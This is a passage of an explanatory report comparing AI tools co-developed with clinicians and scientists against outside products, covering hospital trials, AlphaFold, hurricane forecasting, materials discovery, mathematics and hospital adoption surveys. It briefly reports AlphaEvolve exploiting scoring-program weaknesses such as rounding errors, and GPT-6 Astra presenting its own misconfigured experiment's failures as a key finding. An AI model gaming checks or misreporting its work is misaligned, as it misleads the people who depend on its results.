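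Others thought the two hospitals could hardly settle the matter. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, gathered comments from seven experts, who called the studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and installations differed so much. In Seattle, only 284 children had come from other hospitals. If about half of them arrived after the installation, the fall in mortality from 9.6% to 6.29% means a drop from roughly 14 deaths to 9, too few to show much.

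The rise in deaths at Pittsburgh may also have been partly temporary. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* suggests that five months was not long enough for doctors to adapt to their new routines. The system was also installed in October, so those five months fell largely in winter, when more children have serious chest infections, whereas the 13 months before covered every season. But deaths that happen while staff are learning still matter, and winter alone probably doesn't explain a tripling of the odds of death.

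Later results from other children's hospitals fit the view that preparation matters. The same paper describes a study of 1,291 children in intensive care in which deaths did not change. The study's researchers credited this to tailoring the system unit by unit. Friedman (2010) reports that Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California, which had adapted a commercial system, had 20% fewer deaths hospital-wide in the 18 months after the launch. The researchers there warned that other efforts to improve care may have contributed.

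Neither Pittsburgh nor Seattle built its system, so comparing them is more informative about local adaptation than about co-development. A hospital that buys a finished product can apparently avoid serious harm by changing the work around it, provided its doctors and nurses can insist on those changes. Carcillo thought letting staff get urgent drugs another way would have been ideal, but expected the hospital to reply that, in that case, it shouldn't have the system at all. Seattle also benefited from buying a system whose faults another customer had already found.

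### When developers test their own tools

Most of the results in favour of co-developed tools come from the tools' own developers. This problem was known long before modern AI. In a 2005 review in the medical journal *JAMA*, Amit Garg and colleagues examined 100 trials of computerised clinical decision support. The tools improved clinicians' performance in 74% of the trials whose authors had also developed the system, and in 28% of the others. In 2013 Pavel Roshanov and colleagues analysed 162 randomised trials for the *BMJ* and found that the odds of success were about four times as high when the developers did the evaluation.

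These figures mostly describe clinicians' behaviour. Only 52 of the trials in Garg's review measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement. AI Consult's result, better notes without a clear benefit to patients, is therefore typical of decision support over several decades.

One of two obvious explanations for the gap is that developers have better tools to test. They often work in the hospital where the trial takes place, they know its routines, and they can fix a fault the day someone reports it. If so, the gap is evidence for co-development, because outside evaluators often test a tool far from the people who understand it.

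The other explanation is that developers give their tools easier tests. They choose the site, the comparison and the measure of success, and may naturally choose the measure that the tool was designed to improve. They may also delay the trial until the tool is doing well, or never publish a failure. They can do all of this without being dishonest. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, since all the trials that Roshanov and colleagues analysed were randomised.

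The recent studies show how hard it is to separate the two.

| Tool | Who made it | Who tested it | What the researchers randomised | Main result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health | A team in which several people had ties to the company | Nothing | 19% fewer deaths when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly |
| COMPOSER | University of California San Diego | The same university, including the model's developers | Nothing | 17% fewer deaths than forecast |
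| AI Consult | Penda Health and its records supplier, using OpenAI's model | Mostly outside researchers, with some Penda staff | Clinicians | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| Transpara | ScreenPoint Medical | Mostly Swedish hospital and university researchers | Patients | Interval cancers not meaningfully increased |

The two systems with the most impressive results for patients are the only two that their own developers tested without randomisation. Unlike the others, both also dealt with a deadly illness, where a good tool can save the most lives, so their results are only weak evidence that the developers' tests were easier.

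AI Consult offers a better check because two groups studied nearly the same tool in the same clinics. Penda and OpenAI ran the first study and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with the tool. The later trial had funding from the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. The independent physicians who graded that trial also found that diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool, which supports the more generous explanation in this case. The check isn't perfect, since two Penda employees with stock options helped plan the trial, and the graders in both studies relied on notes that the tool could influence.

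Suppliers' tests of their own products deserve the same suspicion. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in Michigan's test than in the company's own. However, someone with no stake in a product will eventually test it if it has many customers, while a tool used in only one hospital may never get an independent test unless the hospital invites an outside evaluator.

None of these studies randomised how a tool was made. A trial could randomly assign half of a group of similar hospitals to redesign a supplier's tool with their staff, while the others used it as supplied. If detecting the difference between AI Consult and no tool takes 139,000 patients, detecting a difference half that size between two versions of it would take about four times as many, or more than 550,000. To be feasible, a trial would have to choose an illness with more frequent bad outcomes, such as sepsis, or settle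 for a measure closer to the clinician's work, such as missed diagnoses that later tests confirm.

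## Evidence from the sciences

Learning whether a medical tool helps can take thousands of patients and months of follow-up. Weather forecasters can check a tool much sooner, by comparing Tuesday's hurricane forecast with the storm's position on Friday, no matter who made the forecast. Scientists who can check a tool this quickly have less need to help build it, because they can find out for themselves when to trust it. If each check takes weeks in a laboratory, they have to rely on the builders' judgement for much longer.

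| Field | What the tool produces | Who built it | What shows whether it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | The shape of a protein | A company | A laboratory structure, which can take months or years |
| Weather | A storm's path and strength | A company, with forecasters' help | The storm itself, within five days |
| Materials | Lists of possible crystals, and samples of some | A company (the lists) and academic scientists (the samples) | Making the crystal, then an expert reading of its X-ray pattern |
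| Drug design | New molecules | Industrial researchers with chemists | Making and testing each molecule |
| Laboratory biology | Labels, analyses and DNA designs | A company with research institutes | Experts' own labels for some tasks, new experiments for others |
| Mathematics | Proofs | Companies, mathematicians or both | A computer can check a formal proof, but not whether anyone understands it |

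### AlphaFold and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, built by Google's research company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that structural biologists have contributed to since 1971.

Biologists had also set up a fair test of such predictions long before DeepMind existed. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has collected the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not made public, or will soon work out. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made which. Nobody can train a model on the answers, which rules out the leakage that made some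 medical models look better than they were.

CASP's main score measures how many amino acids a prediction places close to their true positions. Assessors calculate the percentage within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and average the four percentages. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results.

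DeepMind did not choose the proteins, the measure or the judges, so most of the doubts about developers testing their own tools do not apply to this result. Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Germany and one of the assessors, also tried AlphaFold's prediction on a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for about ten years. Using the predicted shape as a guide, his team interpreted its old X-ray data in half an hour.

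CASP shows how accurate a method is in general, but a biologist needs to know how reliable the prediction is for one protein. AlphaFold therefore gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence, and scores below 50 often mark stretches with no fixed shape. A separate score estimates how reliably the model has placed two parts of the protein relative to each other, since it can predict both parts correctly but arrange them wrongly. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that 58% of the amino acids in human proteins scored above 70, so users had a warning about the other 42% from the start.

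AlphaFold's warnings miss some errors. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared its predictions with crystallographic data and found substantial errors in about 10% of the parts predicted with very high confidence. Someone designing a drug to fit a pocket in a protein would still want a laboratory structure of that pocket.

Even so, AlphaFold is the strongest case for external delivery in the sciences. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free, and biologists adopted them without having helped design the system. Some of DeepMind's team had scientific training, including John Jumper, who led the work and had studied theoretical chemistry. More importantly, the field had already turned much of its hard-to-transfer knowledge into a public archive and an agreed way to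 score predictions. Few hospital departments could give a supplier such complete information.

Scientists also need access to a tool before they can check it. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, many researchers protested that they could not test the results properly. DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later.

### Google's hurricane model

DeepMind's hurricane model is harder to class as an outside product. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) and Colorado State University. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett also describes a direct partnership to develop the model. Forecasters still give DeepMind regular feedback, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).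 But the meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros that most people who design such models are software engineers.

Traditional weather models and DeepMind's model both start from current conditions. Traditional models then solve the equations of the atmosphere, while DeepMind's applies patterns learned from past weather and thousands of past storms. DeepMind's model runs much faster, but meteorologists often can't tell why its forecasts are right or wrong. The National Hurricane Center tested AI models before relying on them, and its forecasters began using them alongside traditional models in 2025.

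The NHC grades its own forecasts after every season. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measure the distance between where a forecast put the storm and where the storm was. They also calculate skill, which allows for how hard a season was to predict:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no information about the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the NHC's two-day forecasts missed by an average of 53 nautical miles and had a skill of 72%, which implies that the baseline missed by about 190 nautical miles.

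The table compares DeepMind's model with the NHC's official forecasts for 2025. Each comparison covers the same set of forecasts. The comparisons exclude the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific storms because the model wasn't available yet.

| | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Path, 12 to 36 hours ahead | Model slightly better | Official forecast among the best |
| Path, 48 to 72 hours ahead | Model slightly better | Model better |
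| Path, 96 to 120 hours ahead | Official forecast at least as good | Model better |
| Strength | Official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours, about equal otherwise | Official forecast among the best throughout; model the best single model only up to 48 hours |

These figures are public, so anyone can use them to correct both partners' publicity. In 2025 the official forecast often failed to surpass every individual model in predicting storms' paths, although Hogsett says that it does. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* claims that the NHC found DeepMind's model the best individual one for both path and strength. That omits the eastern Pacific, where regional hurricane models predicted strength better from 60 hours onwards.

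The forecasters in this comparison could see the model's output before they issued the official forecast, but in several rows of the table they were still less accurate than the model. Doctors who work with an AI that is more accurate than they are show the same pattern.

The model's lead seems to have grown in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) presents figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The model's five-day forecasts of a storm's path had errors up to 30% smaller than the NHC's. The two were about equally accurate in forecasting strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their usual biases did best. These are not the NHC's own figures, and they are weak evidence about the Atlantic, which had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up*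 (2026).

That hurricane, Isaias, came in October. Conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle. The NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better.

Forecasters add stability, which the error figures don't measure. A model's predicted path can swing back and forth every six hours, and a county can't order and reverse an evacuation each time. Forecasters therefore change their predictions gradually until they are sure that a shift is real. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest errors in path, but its predictions at first shifted much more than the official forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, official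 forecasts changed less between updates than those of the leading models they compared, though DeepMind's was too new to include.

Official forecasts also detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models did over those three years. This matters because a storm that suddenly strengthens near the coast leaves little time to prepare. Most of that record predates DeepMind's model, so it doesn't show whether forecasters would keep the advantage.

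Meteorologists' involvement doesn't guarantee a good model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts built its own AI model, which predicted the paths of storms well in 2025 but underestimated their strength so badly that a forecast from past averages would have been more accurate. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a correction that cut the error by two thirds in tests on the 2025 storms. The fault was easy to find because forecasts can be checked against measurements of every storm.

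### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), by Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind, describes GNoME, a system that looks for new, stable inorganic crystals. A crystal counts as stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. GNoME generates candidates, partly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates each one's energy. A crystal that nobody has made can't be measured, so a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics checks the promising candidates, and its results go back into training.

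Over several rounds, the share of candidates made by altering known structures that passed this check rose from under 6% to more than 80%. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known compounds. About 380,000 of them remained stable when the researchers also compared them with one another. The check was itself a calculation, so it can show that a crystal is stable in theory but not that a chemist can make it or would want to.

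The DeepMind team noted that other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals GNoME had predicted. That is good evidence that GNoME can predict real structures, but weaker evidence of discovery, because those scientists had not needed it.

For *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed DeepMind's published crystal predictions. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that would rule out most practical uses. They also objected to calling the entries "materials", a word they would reserve for substances with a demonstrated use. DeepMind stood by its paper and noted that others had made hundreds of the predicted crystals.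 The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since predictions about stability can be correct even if few of the compounds are useful to chemists.

A second paper published the same day, Szymanski and colleagues (2023), seemed to offer a quick way to test such predictions. It described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Software chose recipes based on the scientific literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the products with X-rays. Another program identified the products. If less than half of a sample was the intended compound, the software tried another recipe. The researchers reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had selected the targets using stability data from DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database.

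Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined 43 products reported in the original paper and concluded that none was a new material. They found four recurring faults in the analysis, the most important of which concerned how the atoms were arranged. The software might predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regularly alternating positions, when in the real sample the metals are scattered at random over those positions. Chemists may have known the mixed version for decades. An ordered crystal usually produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, so a specialist can often tell the two apart. Leeman and colleagues thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

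Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. His reply is a reasonable defence of the robots, which mixed, heated and measured samples for 17 days. It doesn't defend the claim that the compounds were new, because that claim depended on the analysis.

Materials scientists built the A-Lab in their own laboratory, for their own work. They had the expertise to read the diffraction patterns but left that step to software, and critics found the faults by reading the published patterns. Even when experts help design a tool, someone still has to check its output.

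At the A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, checking the 380,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable this way would take about 305 years, not counting specialists' review of the results. Chemists therefore need help choosing which few to make, and a long list of predictions doesn't provide that.

### Chemists' preferences in molecule design

In drug design, a generative model can propose thousands of molecules in an hour, but chemists can make and test only a few. One solution is to train a second model on what experienced chemists would choose, and use its scores to guide the first.

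*Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung et al., 2023) describes a model trained on more than 5,000 choices made by 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. Over several months, the chemists looked at pairs of molecules and picked the one they preferred. The model's AUROC for predicting which molecule a chemist would pick rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to 0.74 with 5,000. The researchers then used the model's score to steer a program that designs new molecules towards those the chemists would probably like.

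An AUROC of 0.74 is better than it looks, because the chemists often disagreed and no model could match all of them. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between chemists was 0.40 in one early round and 0.32 in another. When chemists saw the same pair twice, agreement between their own two answers was only about 0.6.

The study shows that a few thousand quick choices can convey knowledge that chemists find hard to write down. But the researchers measured success against the chemists' opinions, not against whether the molecules worked as drugs. If the chemists share a mistaken dislike of some type of molecule, the design program will avoid it too, and nobody will make the molecules that would reveal the mistake. A company could guard against this by making and testing a few molecules that the model scores poorly.

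### AI agents in biology laboratories

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced partnerships with two American research organisations, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute. The partnerships aim to put AI into scientists' daily work rather than deliver one large result. Jonah Cool, who runs Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, contrasted them with AlphaFold. "It's about working with teams across the scientific process," he told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*.

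The partners plan to build agents on Claude, Anthropic's general model, so the institutes don't have to train their own. At HHMI's Janelia campus in Virginia, they will develop specialised agents that connect experimental knowledge with the laboratory's instruments and analysis software. Anthropic (2026) says this will let the tools "evolve in direct response to real experimental needs". Anthropic also expects to learn about failures that don't appear in more controlled settings.

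The Allen Institute lists four jobs for its agents: describing and cataloguing brain data, analysing different kinds of data together, designing DNA, and classifying brain cells by properties such as shape and function. The institute describes agents that can do these jobs independently, while Anthropic emphasises that researchers will stay in control. This difference could matter a good deal, because the results of some jobs are easier for a scientist to check than others.

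Cell classification is the easiest to check, because specialists can label a few hundred cells themselves and compare their labels with the agent's. Checking a DNA design requires a laboratory experiment. A pattern that an agent finds in a huge dataset may be the hardest to check, because no single researcher can see every connection in such data, as Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute told Goldman.

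Cool also gave the example of a scientist who wants to run 100 experiments but has money for only ten. If an agent picks the ten and four succeed, the scientist still won't know whether the agent chose well, because the other 90 might have succeeded just as often. Running two or three of the rejected experiments, chosen at random, would provide some evidence, but the scientist would have to give up a few that the agent preferred.

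The announcements describe plans and give no measurements. The Allen Institute hopes to reduce months of analysis to hours, but nobody has yet published a comparison of these agents with ones developed away from the laboratories. The partnerships are therefore a good example of what supporters of co-development want, but they are not yet evidence that it works.

### Proofs and understanding

Mathematicians have the easiest check for one kind of error, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but once they have, it hardly matters who or what wrote the proof.

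In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that this is not enough. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) published, they accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many areas, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding. A famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because nobody could solve it without new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. If a company rushes to announce a solution, it may leave out a proper explanation or credit to earlier work.

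The medallists also worry about students, because supervisors often set problems to develop a student's skills, and a finished answer from a machine doesn't do that. They say in the statement that the decisions of the people who control the technology will largely determine whether it helps or harms the field, but they do not ask companies to let mathematicians design their models.

More than 7,000 people signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" within about a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with it. He replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of understanding and proof have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, an argument too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen thought that a whole community might have to work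 out what an AI's proof means, as it does with difficult human proofs.

Both sides have interests, since Nguyen's employer builds such systems and the medallists are defending their profession. Neither side measures understanding. But they agree that people will have to do a lot of work after a proof arrives, and the way a company delivers it can make that work easier or harder.

In an early example, DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems. A computer had verified the proofs, but Scientific American reports that the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Until then, mathematicians could confirm the answers but could not properly study how the system had found them.

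A project led by mathematicians went differently. In 2020 Peter Scholze, who later signed the medallists' statement, asked for help checking a proof he wasn't completely sure of. Within about six months, volunteers led by Johan Commelin had used Lean to verify the part that worried him most. The software only checked steps that people had written, so this was not an AI success. But Scholze said that explaining the argument in such detail had shown him what made it work. A finished formal proof from a company would have given him the same certainty, but probably less of that understanding.

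Mathematicians can also work with a company's system directly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for mathematical objects, scores the results and improves the best programs. It matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several. The researchers found that expert advice in the instructions often led to better results, though they did not run a controlled comparison.

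They also found that the system would exploit any weakness in the scoring program, such as rounding errors. An automatic check is reliable only if passing it means solving the problem. Mathematicians had to notice the false successes and write stricter checks, much as the UCSF team had to notice the leak in its head-injury model.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Much research can't be verified by a formal checker or tested against an event such as a storm, so scientists have to judge the work themselves. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics. It grades the results by the standard it expects of employees.

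Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, in November 2026, none of six recent models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so a laboratory choosing between them on that basis would have had no reason to prefer either. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

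The October round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, used 11 tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models in this round but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. A reader who knew how such experiments work would suspect the set-up on seeing the empty answers, but one who read only the conclusion might have believed it.

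Epoch also tested whether AI agents could invent a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result is based on a single method, so it may not hold for other research problems.

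None of these tests compares a co-developed tool with an outside one, because Epoch used the companies' general models. They do show that users who didn't help build a model can still learn things about the finished version that its benchmark scores don't show. However, Hong and colleagues found that this kind of evaluation took more work than most standard benchmarks.

Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. A colleague can judge a chart at a glance, but the faulty experiment looked like a discovery until someone examined the runs.

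## Who can build, maintain and answer for a tool

Epoch AI could catch a faulty experiment because its staff knew how to interpret the runs. Many hospitals employ nobody with that training, which limits what they can build and how well they can check the tools they buy.

### Where US hospitals get their models

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's annual software survey in 2025. An estimated 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI, which estimates risks such as sepsis or a missed appointment, and 77% used generative AI, which writes text. Among the users of predictive AI, 74% had models from their record-system supplier, 68% had models from another company and 55% had models they called self-developed. Among the users of generative AI, 61% had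 models from their record-system supplier, 85% from another company and 29% had models they called self-developed. The shares add up to more than 100% because many hospitals use several sources.

Probably far fewer than 55% of these hospitals build models from scratch. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means local adaptation of commercial models, such as writing new prompts. The survey had no question about whether nurses or doctors took part, so a self-developed model may not have been co-developed with them.

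The most widely quoted figures on testing come from an analysis of the 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* applies these percentages to all 2,425 hospitals that answered the survey, but they cover only the hospitals that used models, of which there were 1,696 according to MedTech Dive.

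Hospitals that developed their own models tested models more often. Nong and her colleagues attribute this to skill, since people who can build a model can usually test one. This is a reason to have such people, but it doesn't show that building a tool leads a hospital to test it. Richer hospitals and those in large systems also tested more. The survey covered all of a hospital's models together, so it can't show whether home-built models were tested more than purchased ones.

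### Rural, independent and safety-net hospitals

Testing has since become more common, but not among independent hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year. The share rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals that belong to a system, while it went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

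| In 2024 | Independent | In a system | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI | 37% | 86% | 56% | 81% |
| *Of those that used it:* | | | | |
| Had models from the record-system supplier | 82% | 79% | 86% | 77% |
| Had models from another company | 40% | 54% | 38% | 58% |
| Had self-developed models | 23% | 55% | 43% | 53% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 41% | 76% | 60% | 75% |
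| Tested all or most models for bias | 31% | 62% | 50% | 61% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a larger system seems to matter more than where it is. A rural hospital that reports a self-developed model may well be using one that its parent system built. This could work well, because the parent can pay for engineers, but the model is still an outside tool to the rural hospital's nurses.

A small hospital would struggle to test a model even with a statistician on staff. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a year and 30 develop sepsis. If an alert catches 18 of the 30, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The hospital would need several years of records to tell a good alert from a mediocre one, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the alert.

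Nong told Tradeoffs (2025), a health policy podcast, that hospitals with few resources have "two bad choices". They can use tools they can't check, or go without and lose any benefit the tools offer. She would like the government to pay for shared expertise, as it did for the regional centres that helped small organisations adopt electronic records. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recommends that suppliers provide ready-made tools for local testing, and suggests that similar hospitals pool their data on rare conditions. It also questions whether hospitals that can't safely evaluate an AI system should use one. Going without would protect patients from bad tools, but also keep good ones from many poor and rural patients.

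Nong also had hopes for a federal rule that makes suppliers of record systems tell customers how they designed and tested their models. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping much of that rule. Without that information, a small hospital would find it even harder to judge a model.

Generative AI is reaching critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, faster than predictive AI did. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that these hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. Hospitals may be getting access to generative AI before they routinely test their AI tools. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that in 2024, 28% of hospitals that used predictive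 models without routinely testing or monitoring them already had generative AI in their record systems.

### What a tool costs to build and run

Published costs vary greatly, mainly because they cover different parts of the work. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes one of the cheaper projects, a platform that runs AI models on scans. One software engineer built it in six months, and the hospital's information services staff needed roughly another month to set it up. Maintenance takes about 0.3 months a year. Computing cost about $5,000 for 10,000 studies, or 50 cents each. These figures leave out the cost of making a model and proving that it works, because the platform runs existing models.

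*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* gives a much higher planning estimate for a complete programme built around a model that predicts which cancer patients will need emergency or hospital care. Software, training and compliance come to $1 million in the first year and $200,000 a year after that. The part-time nurse and advanced practitioners who act on the predictions add $113,000 a year, bringing the six-year total to about $2.7 million. The projection that the programme will pay for itself in the first year assumes that staff can prevent 35% of the emergencies, which a model can't guarantee.

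Training a language model in-house costs even more. *Economics and Equity of Large Language Models* estimated in 2024 that a mid-sized health organisation would spend $2 million to $5 million a year on staff alone. Few hospitals now have a good reason to train their own model, since they can build on a general one.

Even a small custom model needs a lot of doctors' time. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes a tool that sorts messages from patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each of 1,280 messages, making 3,840 judgements before anyone settled the disagreements, and the team expects to recalibrate the tool from time to time. A general language model doesn't need such training data, but the hospital still needs judged examples to test it. The hospital also pays a fee for every use, and the supplier can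 change or withdraw the model.

Those fees can be small or very large, depending on the design. *Generative AI costs in large healthcare systems, an example in revenue cycle* considers a health system replacing its own billing models with a commercial language model. At the 2025 GPT-4.1 prices it uses, reading a 3,000-token note and writing a short answer costs about 0.7 cents, or about $5,000 a year for 2,000 notes a day. If the health system asked a separate question about each of 1,000 groups of billing codes for each note, the annual cost would be about $5 million. Prices have fallen a good deal since then, but the ratio between the two designs' costs hasn't changed. *Paying for clinical AI* cites a study in which putting 50 questions into one prompt cut costs by up to 17 times, but a hospital needs someone who knows enough to do this.

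Buying a tool doesn't remove the need for staff either. The same article describes an academic health system that offered an AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians, apparently at no extra charge per user. A team of ten handled installation, training and support. As part of the deal, some hospitals also let the supplier use their patients' records to develop products it will sell elsewhere.

### When the data drift or the builder leaves

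A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that followed four models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. Their performance declined gradually as the patients changed, most noticeably at one year. A useful model can also distort the data used to retrain it. If an alert leads nurses to treat patients in time, the retrained model may learn that those patients were never in danger, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma patients.

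A supplier can watch for such changes across many hospitals, though it may be slow to see a problem that affects only one. An in-house team can see a problem at its own hospital and fix it in a week, if the team still exists. The imaging platform needs only about nine days of maintenance a year, but the work has to be done by someone who understands the code. If the engineer who spent six months building the platform leaves, a new engineer may take months to learn it. The hospital association's survey has no question about how many home-built tools fall out of use after their engineers leave.

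Hospitals can reduce the risk by having two people who know each tool, written instructions for retraining it, and a date by which someone must test it again or switch it off. Few clinicians would volunteer for this dull work, so the hospital has to budget for it from the start. Suppliers also go out of business or stop supporting a product, and then the hospital usually can't repair the tool even if it has good engineers.

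### What coding agents change

Coding agents could shorten the six months of programming, the largest item in the imaging platform's budget. In an April 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, to build models for 12 medical imaging tasks described in ordinary language. Six were simple requests, such as a tool to find fractures on wrist X-rays. The other six added conditions about how the model should work or how doctors would use it. The agent wrote a first version and then had up to 30 half-hour rounds to improve it. It kept a change only if the model's score rose on a validation set, and it never saw the test data.

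On five of the six simple tasks, the final model was significantly better than the agent's first version on the main measure. On the task of telling melanoma from harmless moles, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.94. At a setting that cleared 80% of the harmless moles, the final model caught 91% of melanomas, up from 60%. In one version of the wrist task, fractures were marked on only 5% of the training images. The agent trained a detector on those images and used it to mark many of the others, which is a sensible way to save doctors' time.

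Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays can score well by spotting the drain, which doesn't help with undiagnosed patients. A clinician pointed this out and asked for a model that didn't depend on drains. The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent suggested building a separate drain detector first, and the clinician agreed. The share of false alarms that came from images with a drain dropped from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. On drain-free X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya, Japan, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

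Zhao and colleagues compared the model with one built without the clinician's request, so this is one of the few results that come close to isolating what a clinician adds. But it covers only one task, which they chose to illustrate the value of clinical expertise. Specialists in medical imaging have also known about chest drains for years, so a well-read engineer could have made the same request.

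Six clinicians tried the system separately through a website and filled in a questionnaire. All six found the communication efficient and agreed that the agent had understood their goals. Three said the models would need extensive outside testing before anyone used them on patients. The study had no ordinary development team for comparison, so it can't show whether clinicians get better or cheaper models from an agent than from engineers. The typical wait for a first working version was under 20 minutes, which doesn't include the months of testing that should follow.

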